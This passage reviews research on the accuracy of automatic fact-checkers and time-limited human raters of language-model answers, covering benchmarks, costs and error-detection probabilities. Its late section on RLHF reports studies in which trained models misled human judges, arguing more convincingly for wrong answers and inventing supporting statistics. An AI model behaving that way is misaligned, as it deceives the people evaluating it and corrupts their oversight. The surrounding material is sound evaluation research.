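People also have trouble judging claims from search results alone. For *VeriScore*, three annotators judged 320 claims from models' answers on a range of subjects, using up to ten Google results for each. They found 55% of the claims supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't cover some part of the claim. Many of the claims that a search-based checker marks "not supported" may also be ones that the snippets neither support nor contradict.

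Huang and Chen found that the choice of search engine hardly affected their totals. When they replaced Google with a Wikipedia search, their checker's count of supported facts per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the correlation for unsupported facts was 0.82. These correlations again compare totals, so two checkers that each reject five facts in one answer and ten in the next would correlate perfectly even if they never rejected the same fact.

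### Comparisons with planted errors

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared mistakes and the need for a referee by planting the errors themselves. Findeis and colleagues did this with 100 prompts from LongFact. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each prompt, most of them five sentences long. The team then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In one pair, the worse answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys instead of eight and suggests that sabotage may have contributed to its tilt.

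Three non-expert annotators and several automatic judges had to pick the better answer in each pair. The judges used GPT-4o with either a short prompt or a long one, which told the model to write its own answer first for comparison. Findeis and colleagues tested each prompt with and without a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE:

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% |
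| GPT-4o, short prompt, with fact-checking tool | 81% |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o, long prompt, with fact-checking tool | 80% |
| Human annotators, ties left out | 77% |

The annotators declared a tie in 18% of their judgements. Leaving these out overstates their accuracy, because they probably chose "tie" when they couldn't tell the answers apart. They picked the right answer in 77% of the remaining judgements, which is 63% of the total. If they had guessed at random instead of declaring ties, they would have reached 72%. The checker's lead is therefore 4 points if ties are left out, or 9 if they are counted as random guesses. With only 100 pairs, the standard error of the checker's own score is about 4 points, so a 4-point lead could be due to chance, though a 9-point lead is harder to dismiss.

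Web search was not the main reason for the automatic checkers' success. The long prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, slightly above the annotators, and the fact-checking tool added only two more points. Findeis and colleagues also found no notable improvement when they gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure. With the short prompt, the model improved because the procedure split the answer and checked every fact in turn.

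The way the team made the errors may have given the automatic checkers an advantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the original answers, and people then altered them. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to choose text they would have been likely to write themselves. A closely related model such as GPT-4o might therefore choose the original answer because the altered wording is slightly less natural, a cue the human annotators didn't have, without detecting the error.

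Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue held the annotators back. This is plausible, but they did not test it. An annotator with enough time to look up every name and date in both answers should have found most of the planted errors.

### Two students and a small model

Chen and colleagues also had a newer model, gpt-5-nano, label the 200 biographical claims that their two graduate students had labelled. The researchers gave the model each person's Wikipedia article instead of having it search for evidence. They told it to quote the passage on which it based each verdict and to answer "false" if a claim was ambiguous. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

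These rates show that the model's labels resembled each student's slightly more than the students' labels resembled each other. They also contain some information about accuracy. With three labellers and only two possible labels, at least two always agree, and the share of claims on which all three agree is

(0.765 + 0.770 + 0.730 − 1) / 2 = 0.63.

The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, and the model disagreed with both of them on about 10%. One student disagreed with both the model and the other student on 14% of the claims, and the other student did so on 13%. If the majority was always right, the model was about 90% accurate and the students were about 86% and 87% accurate.

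The majority won't always be right, but another assumption leads to similar figures. Suppose the three make mistakes independently, and mislabel true and false claims equally often. Two labellers with accuracies *p* and *q* then agree at a rate *A* for which

2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

Each pair has one such equation, and solving all three gives about 89% for the model and 84% for each student. If the labellers tend to misread the same claims, all these figures are too high. The model's lead is also small for a sample of 200, and Chen and colleagues do not say which sources the students consulted. If the students did not have the Wikipedia article, the model had an advantage unrelated to judgement.

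Results for crowdworkers may not carry over to other annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, human coders and 165 US crowdworkers on sorting texts into categories, which involves no fact-checking. Agreement between the models and the coders closely followed agreement among the coders, and both fell on tasks where labels were less reliable. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often on every kind of task. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage the crowdworkers from using a language model. A checker that beats crowdworkers may therefore be worse than trained annotators. That would fit the opposite results that Mitchell and colleagues and Min and colleagues obtained in the same year.

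The crowdworkers also disagreed more with one another about texts on which the models disagreed. The chance that two randomly drawn labels differed was 14 percentage points higher where the models agreed least than where they agreed most. If the same is true of fact-checking, many disputes between people and checkers concern debatable claims, such as whether one music video makes somebody a producer. A referee has to choose how to read such a claim because better evidence can't settle it, so the rule for debatable claims partly determines whether the person or the checker is judged correct.

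## Where do automatic checkers still fail?

Automatic checkers have done best on biographies and short explanations, where one line on a web page often settles a claim. Deep research reports are harder. Huang and colleagues ran several checkers on the 621 test sentences of DeepFact-Bench, the benchmark they built from the reports their experts had checked. All the checkers used GPT-4.1, apart from one run with GPT-5:

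| Checker | What it reads | Correct verdicts | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | search snippets | 52.5% | 37% | about 23% |
| FactCheck-GPT | search snippets | 55.0% | 51% | about 38% |
| SAFE | search snippets | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% |
| FIRE | search snippets, with repeated searches | 58.5% | 58% | about 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | passages from web pages | 69.1% | 99% | about 77% |
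| DeepFact-Eval | whole documents | 83.4% | 88% | about 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | whole documents | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% |

The last column follows from the published precision scores and the share of supported sentences, about 60%. With that share, a program that always answered "supported" would have scored slightly higher than any of the four checkers that read snippets.

SAFE and DeepFact-Eval, the agent that Huang and colleagues built, accepted similar shares of the unsupported sentences, but SAFE recognized 41% of the supported ones and DeepFact-Eval 88%. Suppose a report has 300 sentences and 81 are unsupported, which is the rate (27%) among the unaltered test sentences. SAFE would flag about 195 sentences, 130 of them wrongly. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would flag about 88, 26 of them wrongly. Each would miss between 15 and 20 of the unsupported sentences.

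GPT-Researcher, a general research agent repurposed as a checker, makes the opposite mistake. It accepts nearly everything because it tends to treat text on the same topic as support. With a larger search budget, its accuracy slipped to 68.3% and its price per sentence rose from $0.18 to $0.28.

### Why snippets fall short

Checkers that read only snippets miss most of the text on a web page. Wan and colleagues found that snippets averaged 24 words, while the pages they came from averaged about 7,000. A snippet is often enough to check a date of birth, but checking a sentence in a research report may require details from several parts of a paper.

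One sentence in DeepFact-Bench stated that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment correlated with higher engagement among language learners (r = 0.798), while negative emotions reduced participation. The study does report a correlation of 0.798, but it treats all "achievement emotions" as a single quantity without separating positive from negative ones, so the expert marked the sentence as contradicted. A snippet could confirm the number without revealing this problem.

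When a checker wrongly marks a true sentence as "unsupported", it is usually because no snippet states the whole claim. This can happen even if the evidence is a few paragraphs further down the page. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) found similar behaviour in open models that were given only the five best-matching sentences for each scientific claim. Qwen3 returned "not enough evidence" for 34% of the claims labelled as supported, and Llama 3.1 did so for 24%. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the five sentences did not necessarily contain the evidence behind the label.

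The scoring partly explains the snippet readers' poor result on DeepFact-Bench. These checkers split each sentence into facts, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if every fact passed. If a checker accepts 74% of supported facts and its mistakes are independent, it accepts only 41% of supported three-fact sentences (0.74³), which matches SAFE's result. SAFE may therefore be considerably better at checking single facts than the table suggests, but the lower figure still applies to checking whole sentences.

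DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence. It first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means, then writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents and has a smaller model summarize them. Because a summary may omit an important detail, the agent also checks each document for answers to specific follow-up questions. If the evidence is still not enough, it runs a second round of searches before deciding.

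The agent's remaining mistakes are subtle. It accepted a claim that some researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts, because a later paper described their work that way. The expert looked up the original work and found that it had used existing language models as judges, without training any models. In another case, the agent confirmed that a system had been tested on the question sets named in the report, but missed that the report wrongly called one of them "multi-hop" (requiring several steps of reasoning).

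### Labels revised with the winning agent's help

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison. When the experts revised their labels, they reviewed verdicts from three agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval, one with GPT-4.1 and one with GPT-5. If an expert accepted a wrong verdict from either version, that verdict is scored as correct, and a rival that gave the right one is marked wrong.

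The experts usually kept their correct labels when the agent disagreed. In the first round of review, SmolAgents, another general-purpose agent, was wrong on 23 hidden claims that the experts had originally labelled correctly, and the experts changed their label on only four of them. They did not know how good any of the agents were.

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 leads FIRE by 25 points. A wrong label can widen that gap by at most two items, by raising DeepFact-Eval's score by one and lowering FIRE's by one. For the bias to explain the whole lead, at least 12.5% of the labels would have to be wrong in exactly this way. At the end of the process, the labels were wrong on 9% of the hidden claims, and not all of those errors can have favoured the agent. If the other labels are about as good, the bias could explain some of the lead but not all of it.

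The test sentences come from only 15 reports, which also makes the size of DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher uncertain. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reports, the lead ranged from about 7 to 23 points.

### Finding evidence is harder than judging it

Niwa and colleagues separated these two skills by giving six models the same Japanese claims with different amounts of evidence. Four were open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5). The models had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score 0.313.

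| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Long extract from the right page | Short extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

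The models score similarly when they are given only the deciding passage. When they have to pick the right page from as many as ten, the open models score 0.05 to 0.11 lower than they do with the long extract, while the commercial models lose almost nothing. Even the commercial models do worse with the long extract than with the passage alone, so they sometimes overlook or misread the relevant lines.

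The task in the last column is still easier than real checking, because a program had already run the search and Niwa and colleagues made sure that the extracts included the passage the annotators had used. A checker on the open web may never find that passage.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, estimated how much imperfect retrieval lowers accuracy on four sets of claims from politics, science and the climate debate. Two Llama 3.1 models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given evidence chosen by annotators instead of the documents a search had found.

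Automatic checkers can do worse with bad evidence than with none. One of the four sets contains climate claims from social media, which a checker has to compare with 394,000 scientific abstracts. The larger Llama model judged 54% of these claims correctly without evidence and 35% with retrieved abstracts, which is no better than guessing. The posts are informal and the abstracts are technical, so a search that matches words often returns the wrong papers. A frontier commercial model also scored lower with retrieved evidence than without it.

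The harm is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. A simple program that counted words in the climate claims and used no evidence got 60% right, so the wording of a claim partly predicts its label. The labels are also noisy. When two people relabelled a sample of the errors across the four sets, their kappa was only 0.55.

Two other results also suggest that the best recent models have become very good at judging evidence they are given, while open search remains a common source of failure. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a contest entry for checking scientific claims, which routes each claim by the type of evidence supplied with it. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, it reached 96.2% on a development set that scores claims in pairs, and a review of its failures attributed most of the remaining errors to the test itself. *OpenFC* (2026) trained an agent to search the open web, and its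 accuracy averaged 70.4% over six datasets. The agent did worse on datasets it had not been trained on, especially those about climate and health. The tests and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

### When there is nothing to find

A better search can't help if no accessible source covers the claim. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects in an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. The share of claims it confirmed fell from 94% for well-covered subjects to 56% for obscure ones. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable.

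For the most obscure subjects, a checker with only two labels would report 44% of the claims as unsupported. A reader might mistake this for an error rate, although the audit showed fewer than 2% to be wrong. The paper concludes that the model does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because some of the unverifiable claims may also be false. The audit shows only that the true error rate lies between the two figures.

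### Accepting too much

Checkers can also accept too many claims, particularly when they are given the answer a claim came from. Niwa and colleagues gave the models the original question and the full answer as context, and told them to judge only the claim and not to treat the answer as evidence. The open models still treated it as evidence. When LLM-jp-4 was also given the passage that decides each claim, it labelled 54% of the claims "supported" without this context and 93% with it, and its score fell from 0.741 to 0.370.

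The effect on the commercial models was mostly small. In the same test, GPT-5.1 dropped from 0.776 to 0.714 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.761 to 0.750. This problem has shrunk as well, but it still matters for anyone who runs a small open model to save money. Such a model needs claims that make sense on their own, because showing it the surrounding text to explain a pronoun may lead it to approve the claim.

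Models without search are generous even when they are strong. *EAVer* compared checkers on FaStfact-Bench, the 400 human-labelled answers that Wan and colleagues had assembled:

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 61% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42% | 72.2% |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | 66% | 62.1% |
| VeriScore with GPT-4.1 | 50% | 60.9% |
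| FIRE with GPT-4.1 | 48% | 69.3% |
| EAVer, a small model trained for checking | 36% | 74.1% |

The newer Claude model, working from memory, still accepted two in five unsupported claims, though this was fewer than the three older checkers accepted with a search engine.

SAFE accepted two thirds of the unsupported claims here but only about a fifth of the unsupported sentences in the research reports. The stricter scoring of whole sentences again explains part of this difference. The subject matter probably contributes too, because a search about a familiar topic nearly always returns something that sounds related, and a checker can mistake it for support.

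EAVer's errors suggest as much. The model rates its confidence in each claim before deciding whether to search. On a second benchmark, it correctly judged 85% of the claims it rated with high confidence and 80% of those it rated with the lowest confidence, but only 67% of those in between. For example, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so the wrong year looks plausible. Claims with rare names or technical terms lead to narrower searches and clearer evidence.

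### Worse on the claims that matter most

All six models in the Japanese study were less accurate on the main claims than on the supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, when given the long extract from the right page. The gap was statistically significant for three, including Claude Sonnet 5, which judged 77% of the supplementary claims and 67% of the main ones correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 75% on the supplementary claims and 71% on the main ones.

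One possible reason for the gap is that the questions came from misleading posts on social media, so the main claims concern the points that people had got wrong, while the supplementary claims contain more routine background. A shortage of one label among the main claims doesn't explain the gap, because both kinds of claim had nearly the same mix of labels.

The overall scores don't show this weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models, but three others were more accurate on the main claims. A recent commercial model can therefore still have this problem, even if it handles long answers and multiple pages well.

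### What a machine check costs

Reading whole documents makes checking far more expensive. Huang and colleagues put the cost of snippet-based checking at close to nothing, but DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per sentence. Most of that paid for the text the agent read, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence at $2 per million.

A cheaper version checks related sentences together, so that they share one search and one set of documents. The table applies the published costs to a report of 300 sentences:

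| Version of DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | Correct verdicts | Cost per sentence | Cost for 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $348 |
| Groups of 5 | 77.9% | $0.30 | $90 |
| Groups of 10 | 76.3% | $0.21 | $63 |

An expert who earns $30 an hour and needs 17 minutes per sentence would cost about $2,550 for the same report, 7 to 40 times as much as the machine. The machine's prices are from December 2025, and both prices and models have changed since.

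Checking sentences one at a time instead of in groups of ten costs another $0.95 per sentence and raises accuracy by 7 points, so each additional correct verdict costs about $13. An expert would earn less, $8.50, for a first check of one sentence, although the experts' unaided verdicts were often wrong too.

Checkers now need far fewer searches for ordinary answers. EAVer groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds. It needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE, and was more accurate on both benchmarks in that study. It has not been tested on deep research reports, where a checker has fewer opportunities to reuse evidence because neighbouring sentences may rely on different papers.

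## How much time do paid raters get, and how accurate can their labels be?

Paid raters, who score or compare whole answers, have reported time limits of 3 to 30 minutes per task. A 500-word biography with as many facts per word as ChatGPT's biographies contains about 115 facts. Checking them all takes 38 minutes if a rater can look up each one in an encyclopedia in 20 seconds, and nearly six hours at three minutes each, the pace of the annotators who checked Japanese answers against web pages.

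### The limits raters describe

Google raters told the Guardian in September 2025 that their time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, for answers of about 500 words. WIRED reported five-minute timers the same month. Bloomberg reported the shortest limit in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which drew on interviews with contract workers and on internal documents in which some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

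The guidelines didn't require thorough checking either. They told raters to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search, and for helpfulness ratings they said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called a minor error for someone asking who Jackson was. That is reasonable for a film date, but the same workforce also rated answers about medication doses and state laws, where a wrong detail could matter more.

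Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. It said that ratings don't directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed one worker's statement that an automatic system flagged people for taking too long. Ratings can still influence a model indirectly, for instance through a reward model, so it's unclear from Google's reply how much hasty ratings matter.

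The broadest evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. About 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described fact-checking all day at five minutes per task. Another had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

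A third worker said that the employer paid only for the target time. Under that policy, a rater earning the survey's median wage of $15 an hour gives up 75 cents by spending three extra minutes on a claim. Every week, a third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short. The tasks people skip for lack of time are likely to be the ones with the most to check, so skipping probably affects which answers get labeled at all.

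These are workers' accounts of some projects, and they don't show how much time the typical rater gets. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents worked for 28 companies. One of them, GlobalLogic, employs about 1,400 raters under its contract with Google, according to The Nation (2025).

Raters in academic studies can work just as quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2 minutes 46 seconds. In that time, the crowdworkers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and look for six other kinds of error. Those who only rated overall quality got £0.30 per pair, which implies that a typical pair took them less than 83 seconds.

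### What 15 minutes cover

At three minutes per claim, a rater with 15 minutes can check five of the 115 facts in a biography, or 4%. Suppose ten of the 115 are wrong and the rater picks five at random. If an answer has *N* facts and *E* errors, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (*N* − *E*)/*N* × (*N* − *E* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …

with one fraction for each fact checked. Here that gives

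1 − (105/115 × 104/114 × 103/113 × 102/112 × 101/111) = 0.37.

So the rater finds no errors in 63% of such biographies, although each contains ten. In the 30 minutes allowed earlier, the rater could have made ten checks and would have found at least one error 61% of the time. To find one 90% of the time, the rater would need 23 checks, or 69 minutes.

Comparing two answers is harder, because the rater has to divide the time between them. Suppose the better biography has five errors and the worse one ten, and the rater checks three facts in the better one and two in the worse. The chance of seeing no error at all is

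(110/115 × 109/114 × 108/113) × (105/115 × 104/114) = 0.73.

When the rater does find an error, it is often in the better answer. The rater finds more errors in the worse answer in about 15% of tasks, and more in the better one in about 10%. A rater who chooses the answer with fewer errors found, and flips a coin when the counts are equal, picks the better answer 52% of the time. If the worse answer gets the third check instead, the figure is 58%.

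Raters can check a much larger share of the claims in the same time if the answers are short or the facts are easy to look up. The table repeats the calculation for answers with 11 claims, about the average in the Japanese study, and for 20 seconds per claim. It gives a range when the number of checks is odd, because one of the two answers gets an extra check.

| Claims in each answer | Errors in the two answers | Time per claim | Claims checked in 15 minutes | No error seen | Better answer chosen |
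|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 5 and 10 | 3 minutes | 5 of 230 | 69–73% | 52–58% |
| 115 | 5 and 10 | 20 seconds | 45 of 230 | 3% | 72–75% |
| 11 | 1 and 2 | 3 minutes | 5 of 22 | 42–48% | 54–66% |
| 11 | 1 and 2 | 20 seconds | all 22 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the rater nearly always finds an error but still picks the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, because both biographies contain errors and a sample of 22 or 23 facts from each often doesn't show which has more. Finding a mistake in an answer takes far fewer checks than ranking two answers that both contain mistakes.

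All these figures assume that the rater spends the full 15 minutes checking. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed seven people who read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities, with no facts to look up. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and each person's median fell between 1.8 and 7 minutes. At the 5.2-minute pace, reading and rating two 500-word answers takes almost six minutes. That leaves time for three three-minute checks, and the rater then sees no error in 80 to 84% of the biography tasks.

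With a five-minute limit, this rater would run out of time before finishing reading and scoring the two answers. With a single 500-word answer, the rater would have about two minutes left, enough for six quick encyclopedia lookups but not for one lookup that takes three minutes.

### Raters don't choose at random

An experienced rater would check the facts that seem most likely to be wrong. Names, dates and figures are more often wrong than a statement that a botanist studied plants, and a claim may also look odd. If each wrong fact in the biography is three times as likely to be checked as each correct one, five checks find at least one error 72% of the time, compared with 37% when facts are chosen at random, which is a bigger improvement than doubling the time would bring.

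If the wrong facts instead look more ordinary than the correct ones, and each is only half as likely to be checked, the figure falls to 21%.

Some evidence suggests that errors in chatbot answers don't stand out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked responses from 50 conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as figures that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. A rater who looks for strange statements would miss many of these.

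Raters can also spot some errors from what they already know, without looking anything up. If they have a 5% chance of recognizing each of the ten errors in a biography, they notice at least one in 40% of the biographies. If the chance is 20%, they notice at least one in 89%. The simple calculation is therefore much too pessimistic for a rater who knows the subject. In one of the 50 conversations, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

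How often raters have such knowledge depends on who assigns the tasks. Nearly half of the respondents in the union survey said that, at least several times a week, they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Prior knowledge won't help raters find errors in the other parts.

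Some errors also matter more than others, so a rater may not need to check every claim. Answers in the Japanese study had about three main claims on average. At three minutes each, checking those takes about nine minutes, so a rater with 15 minutes could check every main claim in one answer, or five of the six in a pair. That would be a reasonable basis for a judgement even if the rater missed an error in a minor detail. It is harder to choose which five of the 115 facts in a biography to check.

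The calculation overstates the chance of finding an error because it assumes that every check is correct. The doctoral students who checked research reports missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors, even with about 17 minutes per sentence. If a rater who checks a false claim recognizes the error 70% of the time, the chance of finding an error with five random checks drops from 37% to 27%.

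### What raters go by when they can't check

Raters have to submit a rating even when they run out of time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features instead of evaluating carefully. Findeis and colleagues expect the same for long factual answers, where a rater can easily miss one wrong statement and judge the answer by the quality of its writing.

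Hosking and colleagues' experiment with cautious and assertive answers gives an idea of how strong the effect is. These are the shares of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

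The assertive answers contained the most errors and drew the fewest complaints. Even if every complaint was justified, the crowdworkers caught only 9% of the faulty assertive answers, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers' percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers each. But the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is too large to be sampling error, at least for the ordinary and assertive answers.

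General impressions also affected judgements of fact. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. The researchers suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first, which then influences how they judge each type of error. Overall quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, but it isn't clear which influenced the other.

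Raters can also see citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from a platform where users compare answers by models that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and citations irrelevant to the claim (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as citations that supported it (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though users who had opened the sources would presumably have rated those answers lower.

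In two other studies, people were more discerning about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Answer length also influenced them less than it influenced *Search Arena* users (0.14 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

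A judge can see a mismatch of that kind on the page without opening a source. The *SciArena* result is harder to explain this way, although someone who knows the field can often tell from a title whether a paper fits a claim. Subject knowledge may explain why these users differed from those of *Search Arena*. Longer answers still had an advantage in both studies with results favourable to the judges.

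### Experiments that vary the time

The results on tone and citations show what influences people who check little, but testing whether more time would have changed their minds requires an experiment that varies the time limit.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues asked 760 people to judge 32 news headlines each, half of them false. One group had six seconds per headline, and the other had no time limit. The timed group was right 69.6% of the time and the untimed group 72.7%. Time pressure made people worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to answer "true".

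Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested 110 people on their phones over two weeks. GPT-4 inserted false information into some of the day's headlines, and participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 5. They sometimes had only seven seconds to read a headline, but always had unlimited time to rate it. The reading limit barely changed ratings of true headlines but raised ratings of false ones by 0.22 points, which shrank the gap between the two by about a quarter.

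The two studies differ on whether rushing makes people more likely to believe what they read or just less accurate. The second study's task is closer to what raters do, because participants had to spot model-written errors in otherwise genuine text.

Both effects are small, but neither study is much evidence of how having less time affects fact-checking. People in Sultan and colleagues' pilot took a median of 6.9 seconds without any limit, so a six-second limit hardly hurried participants, who were judging headlines by plausibility. A rater who has 5 minutes instead of 30 loses the chance to look things up, which should reduce accuracy far more than losing a few seconds of thought.

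*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is closer to this situation. Participants with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information better than those with too little. Based on the published statistics, the time limit accounts for about 6% of the variation in their overall scores after setting aside other measured factors, so differences between people mattered much more.

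Extra time also helped less when a language model was available throughout. Participants with sufficient time scored 34% on trustworthiness if they could use a model throughout and 44% if they had none. The paper calls the differences modest and suggests that people who could rely on the model paid less attention to whether sources were credible.

A direct test would give raters 5, 15 and 60 minutes for the same long answers, with web access, and compare their labels with carefully checked ones. Until someone runs that test, the coverage calculation is a better guide than the headline studies to how time limits affect labels for long answers.

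### When models train on hasty judgements

Wrong labels would do limited harm if the mistakes were random, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons and random mistakes tend to cancel out. Even a rater who picks the more accurate biography only 55% of the time (the middle of the range in the first row of the earlier table) provides some information.

Such labels weaken the reward for accuracy. Under the standard formula for reward models, a preference of 55% corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points between two answers. A preference of 73%, which is about what the same rater achieves at 20 seconds per fact, corresponds to a gap of 1 point. So if the two biographies differ only in accuracy, slow lookups reduce the reward for having half as many errors to a fifth of what it would be at 20 seconds per fact.

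The mistakes are systematic if raters judge by tone when their checks don't separate the two answers. Suppose the biography with ten errors sounds more confident, and raters choose it in 60% of those cases. They would then pick the more accurate biography in only 48% of all tasks. The 60% is invented for illustration, but a moderate bias like this can outweigh the information from five checks. A reward model trained on these labels would then score the worse biography slightly higher.

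*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model on rewards of this kind affects human judgement of its output. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on human ratings.) In one task, 35 freelancers judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, the model argued for its choice, and the freelancers had three minutes per judgement. In another, ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

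Wen and colleagues compared judgements of each model before and after training with a reward. "Wrong outputs accepted" covers only questions that the model got wrong both times:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 3 minutes | votes by users of a chatbot comparison site | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
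| Questions, 3 minutes | people's judgements on the same kind of task | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | passing the two simplest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output more often. In the second row, the judges did worse than chance. They didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes both times and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

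The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words, so few judges could have read one in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results don't show how many wrong judgements a longer limit would have prevented. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions could be settled with enough time.

Giving raters more time might not be enough. The reward in the second row came from people who had worked without a time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers themselves as the reward, the trained model misled people far less often. The flaw in the reward therefore seems to matter more than the training itself, and rushed rating is only one source of such flaws. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and both tasks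 differ from rating a chatbot's long answer to an open question.

Ordinary users also sometimes choose inaccurate answers. In two of the conversations checked in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. For those, a rater's label may be only slightly worse without fact-checking, and the developer may want a label based on tone and helpfulness.

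### More raters for the same answer

If one rater can check only five facts, several raters could together check more. If three raters each pick five facts at random from the biography with ten errors, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them finds an error, twice the chance for a single rater.

The usual ways of combining labels lose this advantage. Under a majority vote, two of the three raters have to find an error before the answer counts as faulty, which happens 31% of the time, compared with 37% for one rater. With five raters and a majority of three, the figure drops to 27%. Voting works when most raters can see the right answer, but here the one rater who looked up the right fact is outvoted by those who didn't.

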